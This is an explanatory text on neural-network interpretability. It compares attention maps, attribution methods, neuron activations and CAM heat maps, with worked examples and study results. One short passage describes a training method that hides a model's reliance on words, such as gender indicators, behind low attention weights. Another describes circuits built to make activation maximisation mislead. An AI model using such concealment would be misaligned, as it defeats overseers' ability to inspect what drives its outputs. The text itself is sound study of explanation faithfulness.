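In most experiments, attention maps agree only weakly with attribution scores. This doesn't show which of them is wrong, because attribution methods often agree just as weakly with each other on transformers. Attention weights also differ in kind from attribution scores, since each weight describes only one step inside the network.

### How a position divides its attention

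At each attention layer, the network turns every position's current vector (its list of numbers) into three new ones: a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**. A position compares its own query with the keys of the positions it can draw on. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, give the standard formulas for the weights and the output:

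λᵢ = exp(**q**·**k**ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(**q**·**k**ⱼ/√*d*)

output = Σ λᵢ**v**ᵢ

Here **q**·**k**ᵢ is the dot product, a measure of how well the query matches a key, and *d* is the number of components in each vector. The weights λᵢ are always positive and add up to 1, so unlike attribution scores, they can't show that a word counted against the output.

Suppose a classifier reads "a dull film" and makes its prediction at a final position that draws on the three words. Suppose also that the later layers use only the first number of the attention output, and that a higher value means a more positive review.

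| Word | **q**·**k**/√*d* | Weight | Value vector | Share of the first number | Effect of deleting the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.67 | (0.1, 0) | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| dull | 0 | 0.09 | (−4, 0) | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| film | 1 | 0.24 | (0.2, 3) | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The first number of the output is −0.24, and nearly all of the negative evidence comes from "dull", the word with the smallest weight. "A" has the largest weight but a tiny value vector, so it adds only 0.07. "Film" has a large value vector, but most of it is in the second number, which the later layers don't use.

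The occlusion scores in the last column rank "a" first again, because deleting it changes the other weights, not because of anything it contributes. The remaining weights must still add up to 1, so the weight on "dull" triples to 0.27 and the first number drops to −0.93. Even in a single attention layer, the weights, the shares and the deletion effects produce three different rankings.

A transformer also has residual connections, which add a position's previous vector to the attention output. If the first number of that previous vector is −2, the total is −2.24, and the three words together account for about a tenth of it at this layer. The rest bypassed the attention step, although it may contain information added to that position in earlier layers. After a few layers, the position of "film" may also hold information about "dull", so the network could be using "dull" when it puts a large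 weight on "film".

Huang and Chan propose an attribution method, Grad-ELLM, that takes account of some of this. It multiplies each weight by the value vector and by the gradient of the output score with respect to the attention output, then sets negative results to zero. With the weights in the table and a gradient of (1, 0), the products before the last step are the shares, 0.07, −0.36 and 0.05. The last step would then erase "dull" from an explanation of the positive score and keep it in an explanation of the negative one. (The actual method also replaces the softmax weights with rescaled query–key similarities.)

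### From many maps to one score per word

A reader usually wants one number per word rather than hundreds of attention maps. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of getting it. Two of them, the mean and the maximum, combine the maps by taking the average or the largest weight across all heads and layers. Both then take the scores from the combined map's row for the position where the model makes its prediction.

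Rollout, a method by Abnar and Zuidema, instead estimates how information flows through the layers. It averages the heads' attention matrices in each layer, then averages the result with the identity matrix, in which each position attends only to itself, to account for the residual connection. Finally, it multiplies the matrices from all the layers together.

For example, a model might have two layers with one attention head each and predict from the last word of "a dull film". As in most language models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

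| Weights | a | dull | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, from "dull" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Layer 1, from "film" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Layer 2, from "film" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Mean** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Maximum** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Rollout** | 0.295 | 0.285 | 0.42 |

Mean and maximum attention rank "dull" first, while rollout ranks it last. In layer 1, the position of "dull" attends mostly to "a", so rollout passes part of the weight on "dull" back to "a". Rollout also assumes that half of every vector bypasses attention, which raises the score for "film".

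Rollout ignores value vectors and everything between the attention layers. Its half-and-half split is a convention, and the true proportion varies, as the residual example showed.

How researchers combine attention heads and layers matters just as much in real models. Chlenski and colleagues compared the methods using *r*², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. Mean and maximum attention had an *r*² of about 0.67 to 0.96 with each other, while rollout had at most 0.054 with either of them. A paper that shows "the attention map" of a language model without saying how the heads and layers were combined therefore leaves out information readers need to interpret it.

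### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, most work on this question used a simpler network, made of a BiLSTM and a single attention layer. The BiLSTM reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word, and the attention layer takes a weighted average of those vectors. These weights form the network's only attention map, which many papers had presented as showing which words were responsible for the output.

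Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. They did this for text classification, question answering and natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the same order.

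With the BiLSTM, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Between attention and deletion, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on natural language inference.

When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This supports their explanation that the earlier values were low because a BiLSTM's vector for one word can contain information about all the others. It also makes noise in the ranking of unimportant words less likely to be the only cause, though Jain and Wallace acknowledged that agreement on the top few words might still be strong.

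In their other experiments, they kept the trained network fixed and changed the attention weights. One negative film review had a large weight on "waste". When they shifted the emphasis to "was", the model's output was still 0.01, where 0 is fully negative. Shuffling the review's weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006.

They then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. It mostly failed on hospital notes that the model had labelled as showing diabetes, where a few words were decisive.

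The attention formula may explain why it is often easy to change the attention weights without much effect on the prediction. If the BiLSTM has already spread the evidence across all the positions, their vectors are similar, and any weighted average of them is about the same. We then can't use the weights to identify which word mattered.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently tested a weaker claim, that attention weights show which inputs to the attention layer matter, regardless of which words those inputs came from. They set individual weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and measured the change in the output. Removing the item with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but it left the decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases, even in models whose last attention layer typically covered ten or fewer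 sentences.

Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time, in order of attention, until the model's decision changed. This often took fewer removals than a random order. Ranking items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often took fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models that mix information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance, a milder claim than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper.

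Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace later that year. They found the correlation experiments convincing and aimed their criticism at the alternative weights. A trained part of the network computes the real weights, they argued, so swapping in arbitrary numbers for one text at a time doesn't show that any model would produce them. The existence of another explanation also doesn't make the first one false. They proposed four tests:

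- **Equal weights.** They trained models that had to give every word the same weight. On two news datasets, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell by less than 0.01. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and they dropped both datasets.
- **Random seeds.** They retrained the same model from eight different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. They varied little on short film-review sentences, but a lot on notes of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found for those notes less striking.
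- **Weights as a guide.** They imposed the BiLSTM's weights on a simpler model that sees each word without its context.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole new model to copy the original's outputs while keeping its attention weights as different as possible.

The third test gave the best evidence in favour of attention. These are the simpler model's F1 scores:

| Imposed weights | Diabetes notes | Anemia notes | Review sentences | Full film reviews |
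|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model did better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights do pick out words that are informative about the label. This doesn't show that the BiLSTM relied on those words in proportion to their weights, because a word can be informative about the label even if a particular network based its prediction on other words.

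The fourth test partly supported Jain and Wallace. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found an adversary that matched the original model's F1 score with very different attention weights (average divergence 0.41 to 0.51). They conceded that this should concern anyone who wants the one true, faithful explanation from attention. But the weights diverged less than when Jain and Wallace searched text by text, and the adversaries' weights were mostly poor guides.

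The two sides therefore disagreed more about what an explanation has to do than about the results. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that attention could still provide plausible explanations, and that each model had to be tested to see whether those explanations were faithful.

In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova pointed out that the debate had mostly concerned BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism. They also described a training method that keeps the attention weights on chosen words low while the model still relies on those words. A developer could use it to hide a model's reliance on words that indicate gender, for example. Bastings and Filippova recommended attribution methods instead, because their purpose is to measure the importance of inputs.

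### Is agreement with attribution methods a fair test?

Jain and Wallace treated low correlation with gradients and deletion as evidence against attention, though they acknowledged that neither is ground truth. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues checked whether newer attribution methods agree with each other well enough to serve as a standard. They applied LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP to a BiLSTM and to DistilBERT, a small transformer, using 500 texts from each of five datasets. For DistilBERT, they computed attention with rollout.

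| Average Kendall's τ | BiLSTM | DistilBERT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and attribution methods | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Attribution methods with each other | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

The second row leaves out comparisons between a method and the version of SHAP based on it, which would be similar by construction. On the BiLSTM, the attribution methods agreed less with attention than with each other, as Jain and Wallace had found. On DistilBERT, they agreed slightly more with attention than with each other. On full film reviews, for example, DeepLIFT had a τ of 0.25 with attention and 0.07 with LIME. Low agreement is therefore no more reason to reject attention on this model than to reject the attribution methods.

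Neely and colleagues also repeated the equal-weights test. Equal weights lowered the BiLSTM's accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset, but lowered DistilBERT's by up to 18 points. DistilBERT depended far more on its attention weights, yet its attention map agreed no better with the attribution scores than the BiLSTM's did. An attention layer can be essential to a model's performance even if its weights don't show which words are important.

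They concluded that rank correlation can't measure the quality of an explanation unless the true ranking is known, because a model's behaviour may have several equally faithful rankings. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, there may be no answer to which is more important. This problem of dividing a joint effect may help explain why agreement was lower on tasks with pairs of texts (0.19 across all methods) than on tasks with single texts (0.27).

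A longer version of the paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), recommends checking whether explanations match human intuition for the use at hand, which would measure plausibility. The 2021 version's advice to use diagnostic tests is better suited to measuring faithfulness.

Attention maps sometimes agree fairly well with attribution scores, but this can depend on the attribution method. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) compares explanations of models that summarise news articles. On one of its datasets, attention and DeepLIFT agreed more than any other pair of methods, with 75% of word pairs in the same order and a Spearman correlation of 0.64. Attention and LIME put only 54% of pairs in the same order, close to the 50% expected by chance.

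### Large language models

Chlenski and colleagues studied whether researchers can explain a closed language model, whose internal workings are hidden, by examining an open one. They measured attention in five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models' main task was to answer true-or-false questions about a passage. The researchers deleted each sentence of the prompt in turn, including the instructions and the question, and recorded how much this changed how likely the model was to answer "true" rather than "false".

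Attention maps were very similar across models, with a median *r*² of 0.904 for mean attention. The effects of deleting a sentence were much less similar, with a median *r*² of 0.399 among the open models. Attention explained almost none of the variation in these effects, with a median *r*² among open models of 0.005 for mean attention and 0.003 for both maximum attention and rollout.

These last figures compare one model's attention with another model's response, so they don't directly show how well attention explains the model it comes from. An appendix compares the measurements within and across four Qwen models, and Chlenski and colleagues conclude that no version of attention reliably predicts the effect of deletion. The similarity of the attention maps also limits how much better the same-model result could be. If two models' attention maps have an *r*² of 0.904, and the first model's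 attention has an *r*² of 0.005 with the second model's deletion effects, then the second model's own attention can't have an *r*² above about 0.14 with those effects.

The value of 0.005 is low partly because deletion effects can be positive or negative, while attention weights are never negative. Chlenski and colleagues therefore also compared attention with the size of the effect, ignoring its direction. The table gives the median *r*² between an open model's attention and the response of another model, open or closed:

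| Deletion effect | Mean | Maximum | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| With direction, whole prompt | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| With direction, passage only | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| Size only, whole prompt | 0.199 | 0.118 | 0.040 |
| Size only, passage only | 0.136 | 0.121 | 0.022 |

Mean attention contains some information about how much a sentence matters, but almost none about which answer the sentence supports. Part of the 0.199 comes from the question, which has the most attention and the largest effect. Within the passage, how far deleting a sentence moved the model's final internal vector was a better predictor, with an *r*² of 0.425.

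Deletion is also an imperfect standard. If two sentences both state the answer, deleting either one alone may not change the model's output, just as with the two interchangeable features of the small network. Attention could correctly mark both sentences and still correlate poorly with deletion.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, used a test that avoids this problem. They kept the 20% of tokens (words or pieces of words) that an explanation ranked highest, removed the others, and measured how much of the model's original prediction remained. They did the same with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random selections that preserved less of the prediction than the explanation's selection did, so 50% is no better than chance. They tested mean attention and gradients on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and removed tokens either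 by deleting them or by replacing them with tokens from other texts.

| Model and task | Removal | Attention win rate | Gradient win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, English inference | Deletion | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2, English inference | Replacement | 42.6% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1, English inference | Deletion | 85.2% | 97.2% |
| Mistral, Arabic sentiment | Deletion | 72.6% | 39.9% |
| LFM2, French sentiment | Deletion | 59.6% | 73.4% |

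For Llama 3.2, attention and gradients did about equally well with deletion, given the margin of error of about four points on the attention figure. With replacement, attention did worse than random choice, while gradients hardly changed. For Qwen on the same task, attention scored about 77% with both kinds of removal, so the drop in Llama isn't a general property of attention or of the task.

In deletion tests on short English film reviews, attention outperformed gradients for all seven models. Gradients sometimes ranked the opening word "a" highest in sentences full of words like "gorgeous" and "witty". On long reviews, the two methods performed similarly.

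Changing the wording of the prompt could also reverse which method scored higher. For GPT-2 on the short reviews, attention was 10.7 points ahead of gradients with one prompt and 11.8 points behind with a shorter one. However, GPT-2 classified only 52% and 59% of the reviews correctly with these prompts, so there was little successful classification to explain.

Basu and Chakraborty's results are compatible with those of Chlenski and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. The words with the most attention can be enough to preserve a prediction even if attention is a poor guide to the effect of deleting any one of them. Neither study supports a general preference between attention maps and gradient maps. A method's win rate for one model, language and prompt is weak evidence of how it will do with another, and even for a fixed model and text, the better method can depend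 on how the tester removes the words.

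## What do neuron activations, and heat maps built from them, show?

A neuron's activation shows how strongly the neuron responded to one input. It takes separate calculations to find which inputs make the neuron respond and how much its response changed the output score. A neuron can be inactive on an input and still be the main reason for the score.

The small network contains such a neuron. If *h* is the activation of its one hidden neuron, then

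*h* = ReLU(1 − 2*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *f*(*x*) = 1 − *h* + 0.4*x*₃.

At the baseline *h* is 1, and at the input it is 0, so a display of the activations for this input would be blank. But the formula subtracts *h*, so its fall from 1 to 0 accounts for 1.0 of the score's 1.4 rise. The neuron detects the absence of both *x*₁ and *x*₂, since it is active only in the two of the eight on/off combinations where both are off.

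### How much a neuron affects the output

The quickest measure of influence multiplies the activation by the slope of the output score with respect to it:

*h* × ∂*f*/∂*h*.

This is gradient times input, applied at the neuron instead of at the pixels, so any neuron with an activation of 0 gets a score of 0. In the small network, the slope of the output with respect to *h* is still −1, because the flat part of the ReLU lies between the inputs and *h* and doesn't affect this slope.

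Conductance avoids this problem by comparing the input with a baseline. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced it in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018). It follows the neuron along the same straight line that Integrated Gradients uses, and adds up the neuron's changes, each multiplied by the slope at that point:

conductance of *h* = ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*h* × d*h*/dα dα.

Along the line, *h* falls at a rate of 3 until α reaches 1/3 and then stays at 0. The slope ∂*f*/∂*h* is −1 throughout, so the conductance is (−1) × (−3) × 1/3 = 1.0. The different measures give the hidden neuron these values:

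| Measure | Value for *h* |
|---|---|
| Activation at the input | 0 |
| Slope of the output score | −1 |
| Activation times slope | 0 |
| Drop in score from setting *h* to zero | 0 |
| Drop in score from setting *h* to its baseline value | 1.0 |
| Conductance | 1.0 |

Conductance can also show which inputs a neuron's influence came from. Here, 0.667 comes from *x*₁ and 0.333 from *x*₂, the same scores that Integrated Gradients gives these features. The neuron's score of 1.0 is therefore the same credit measured later in the network, and adding it to the features' scores would count that credit twice.

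In language models, most of this work concerns neurons in the MLP layers, which process each position separately between the attention layers. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, the list of numbers that a position carries from layer to layer, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain. If *a* is the activation, **w** the fixed vector and **g** the gradient of the output score with respect to the residual stream, then the neuron's activation times gradient is

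*a* × (**w**·**g**).

A neuron with an activation of 10 and a **w**·**g** of 0.01 contributes 0.1, while one with an activation of 1 and a **w**·**g** of 0.5 contributes 0.5. An activation display would nevertheless make the first look ten times as important.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use gradient-based attribution to trace circuits, the sets of internal units that together produce a particular behaviour. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for this as the features of sparse autoencoders. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few units from a much larger set.)

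### What activates a neuron

Researchers usually find out what a neuron responds to by collecting the images or passages in a dataset that activate it most. The result depends on the dataset, because a neuron that responds to a rare pattern will seem to respond to something else if the dataset lacks that pattern.

Activation maximisation constructs an input instead. It starts from a blank or random image and changes the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the activation. A penalty keeps the pixel values from growing without limit, so the search looks for the *x* that maximises

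*h*(*x*) − λ × Σ *x*ᵢ².

Without the penalty, the small network's neuron has no maximum, because lowering *x*₁ below zero always raises *h*. With λ = 1, the search ends at (−1, −0.5, 0), where *h* is 3.5. This result correctly shows that *x*₁ and *x*₂ both suppress the neuron and that *x*₁ suppresses it more. But if real inputs contain only zeros and ones, the network would never receive this input, and *h* never exceeds 1 on real inputs. The result also doesn't show that the neuron lowers the output score.

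These synthetic images can mislead more seriously in large networks. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built circuits into a network that made activation maximisation produce arbitrary patterns, unrelated to how the network behaves on natural images. This required tampering with the network, but they also found that ordinary networks process the synthetic images very differently from natural ones. They proved that the method is reliable only for a very small class of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general. The images are therefore better as a source of guesses about how a neuron responds to real photographs, which a researcher can then check, than as evidence.

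### From activations to a heat map

Class activation maps combine the activations of a late layer of an image network with information about one class score. The original version works only for networks that average each channel over the image and feed the averages into a linear classifier, because it uses the classifier's weights. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, replaces those weights with slopes and so works for other convolutional networks too:

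1. Run the network on the image and store the activations of the chosen layer. Call the activation of channel *k* at grid position *p* *A*ₖ(*p*).
2. Compute *g*ₖ(*p*), the slope of the class score with respect to that activation.
3. Average the slopes of each channel over all positions, which gives one weight per channel, *w*ₖ.
4. At each position, compute ReLU(Σ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*p*)), where the sum runs over the channels.
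5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

The slopes tie the map to one class, since the activations alone don't depend on the class.

Grad-CAM++ changes only the channel weights. It ignores negative slopes and gives each position its own factor:

*w*ₖ = Σ αₖ(*p*) × ReLU(*g*ₖ(*p*)), summed over positions, where

αₖ(*p*) = *D*₂ / (2*D*₂ + *D*₃ × the sum of *A*ₖ over all positions).

*D*₂ and *D*₃ are the second and third derivatives of the score with respect to *A*ₖ(*p*). In a ReLU network both are zero almost everywhere, so programs usually apply the formula to the exponential of the score. The factor then simplifies to 1/(2 + *g*ₖ(*p*) × the sum of *A*ₖ), and every weight is multiplied by the same constant, which doesn't affect the finished map.

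LayerCAM uses no channel weights. It multiplies each activation by the slope at the same position, if that slope is positive:

ReLU(Σ ReLU(*g*ₖ(*p*)) × *A*ₖ(*p*)), where the sum again runs over the channels.

Suppose a layer has two channels and only three positions. The three methods then turn the same activations and slopes into different maps:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, activation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
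| Channel 1, slope | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Channel 2, activation | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Channel 2, slope | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Activation times slope, both channels | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| **Grad-CAM** | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Grad-CAM++** | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| **LayerCAM** | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

In Grad-CAM, the positive and negative slopes of channel 1 average to zero, so the channel disappears from the map. Grad-CAM++ drops the negative slope before combining, so the channel reappears, but it gives the channel a single weight, which makes the left and middle look equally important. LayerCAM ranks the left first. None of the maps shows that the middle counted against the class.

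The fifth step explains why these maps look different from pixel gradients. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the last layer of many networks has a 7 × 7 grid of positions. The program stretches these 49 numbers over 50,176 pixels and fills the gaps by interpolation, so the map always consists of smooth patches. A pixel gradient has a separate slope for every pixel, and neighbouring pixels affect the score through different weights, so their slopes can differ sharply or have opposite signs. This difference also helps to explain the results on the malaria images, where Grad-CAM and Score-CAM differed over connected areas while Integrated Gradients and SHAP differed at scattered points.

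A smooth patch in a heat map also shows location less precisely than it seems to. In a deep network, the activation at one position in the last layer can depend on pixels from most or all of the image. The patch marks where the activation was in the layer's grid, but the pixels under it may not have caused it.

### Stability rankings on chest X-rays

The choice between Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM can change a conclusion about which network to use. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. They first trained only the final classifier, on top of layers pretrained on ordinary photographs, and then fine-tuned all the layers. For each network, they compared heat maps from late in each phase, using 2,430 test images that all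 three networks had classified correctly both times.

Their main measure is the overlap between the two maps. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, kept the area above 0.2, and divided the area covered by both maps by the area covered by at least one. A value of 1 means that fine-tuning left the highlighted area unchanged.

| Network | LayerCAM overlap | Grad-CAM++ overlap |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
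| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network when the maps come from LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable when they come from Grad-CAM++. These rankings don't measure how similar the two methods' maps of the same network are, since two methods could produce very different maps that both stay stable. A change in the map isn't necessarily a fault, because fine-tuning changes the network and a faithful map should reflect that.

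The reversal is also weaker than the averages suggest. They weight the classes so that rare ones count more, which gives tuberculosis 53% of the total although it makes up 4% of the test images. A paired test puts InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM at only 0.019, a difference that Elangovan and Ting call negligible, and DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ at 0.127. The results for each class show where the reversal comes from:

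| Class | LayerCAM: InceptionV3 | LayerCAM: DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++: InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++: DenseNet201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.806 | 0.833 | 0.622 | 0.816 |
| Pneumonia | 0.774 | 0.711 | 0.606 | 0.677 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.775 | 0.617 | 0.688 | 0.615 |
| COVID-19 | 0.720 | 0.825 | 0.404 | 0.818 |
| Lung opacity | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.691 |

The leading model differs between the two methods only for pneumonia. Under both methods, InceptionV3 leads on tuberculosis and lung opacity, and DenseNet201 leads on normal and COVID-19 images. The size of the gaps between models changes most, especially for COVID-19, where InceptionV3's overlap falls from 0.720 to 0.404.

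The ranking depends on the measure as well as the method. Elangovan and Ting also correlated the two maps of each network point by point. By that measure, ResNet50V2, which had the lowest overlap, is the most stable of the three networks under both methods. InceptionV3 is the least stable under LayerCAM, with a correlation of 0.220, against 0.368 for DenseNet201 and 0.403 for ResNet50V2. Large highlighted areas could produce this pattern, because two unrelated masks that each cover 87% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.77.

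Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that InceptionV3's parallel pathways give it stable fine detail, which LayerCAM captures, and unstable combinations across scales, which Grad-CAM++ captures. The two methods' formulas are a reason to doubt this. InceptionV3 normally averages each channel over the image directly after the layer Elangovan and Ting used. If their version did too, each channel's slope was the same at every position, so LayerCAM could not use slopes to weight positions differently. The two methods would have differed only in how much weight they gave each channel.

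### Does a neuron have one meaning?

Even a perfect measure of a neuron's influence is of little use to a reader who doesn't know what the neuron represents. For years, most researchers thought that single neurons often had no clear meaning. The best-known of these "polysemantic" neurons, in the image network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network that needs more concepts than it has neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons, which causes little trouble if those concepts rarely occur together. Sparse autoencoders became popular as a way to separate the concepts.

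Some evidence from image networks still supports looking beyond single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components, the combinations of neurons along which a layer's activations vary most. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, the components explained the network more completely than neurons did and were easier for people to understand.

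In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread its evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to publish the cat-and-car example, now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car share. On this account, neurons acquire several uses by generalising. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

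In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from the same model. The increase must therefore come from the tools and the standard of judgement, but these figures don't show how much each contributed.

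The main dispute is over what counts as a single-meaning neuron. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines the term too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on how far into the weaker activations a researcher looks. One neuron, for example, responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to things such as other voyages and steam engines.

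Some of that neuron's activations seemed unrelated to ships, but the next word was often "boat". The labelling tool used only the text before each activation, so it missed what the neuron was helping to predict.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire, a distinction central to their Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the name "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the Gospel of John. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

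That figure is compatible with much more variety in the texts that activate a neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts these texts into clusters by meaning. In one layer of Llama 3.1, a simplified version of the method found about five clusters per neuron on average. A neuron can fire for five kinds of text, but it can only add or subtract the same vector each time, so its outputs must vary less than the texts that trigger it. Later layers may still use that vector differently in different contexts.

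The evidence therefore increasingly supports treating neurons as usable units in modern language models, but it does not establish that each has one meaning. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single or strongly dominant role, but that some are genuinely polysemantic. Using their written descriptions of neurons, a judge model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

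### Comparing activations with input attributions

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether strong activations matter more than weak ones. At each step of the model's computation, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in its expert layers to zero, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A display of only the most strongly activated neurons would therefore include most of those that matter for the model's predictions on average, but it may omit a neuron that matters for a particular output.

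The test also can't detect the kind of influence found in the small network. The hidden neuron there is already at zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing, but the score would be 1.0 lower if the neuron were as active as it is at the baseline. Whether such a neuron counts as important depends on the activation it is compared with, as a pixel's importance depends on the value it is compared with.

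An activation map and an input attribution can therefore highlight different things without contradicting each other. Suppose the V-shape neuron fires strongly at the front of a car, while Integrated Gradients highlights the wheels when explaining the score for "sports car". The neuron may have detected the V shape correctly but had almost no effect on that score. We couldn't determine its effect just from knowing that it has a single, clear meaning, because that meaning is the same whichever class we explain.

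Conductance makes the two comparable. Using the same class score and baseline, we can split each neuron's conductance among the pixels, then add up each pixel's shares across all the neurons in a layer. If all the information from the image passes through that layer, each pixel's total must equal its Integrated Gradients score, by the chain rule. A total that didn't match would point to an error in the calculation. We could also use the split to see how much of the wheels' score passes through the V-shape neuron.

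## Can tests show which explanation is right?

To test an explanation directly, we would need to know how much each feature mattered. Nobody knows this for a large network, and even for the small network, where we have the complete formula, there were several correct answers to how much *x*₁ mattered. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. They check whether a map changes when the network does, whether deleting the top features changes the output, whether a map highlights a feature they planted in the data, or whether it matches what an expert would mark. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, and an explanation can fail any of them without being wrong.

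### Randomising the network

A map that explains what a network has learned should look different for a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. One of them randomises the network's weights:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
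3. Do the same with the next layer down, and continue until all the weights are random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient method that sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, which produces clean, sharp pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM map, also failed the test.

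For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison included the scores' signs. In a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several groups of layers were random, and the absolute scores still correlated with the original ones. But the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

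The formula for gradient times input is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose a handwritten digit covers a fraction *p* of an image and the rest is black, which the network receives as zeros. Every background pixel then scores 0, whatever the weights are. If two networks have completely unrelated slopes, the rank correlation between their absolute scores is still

ρ = 3(1 − *p*) / (3(1 − *p*) + *p*²).

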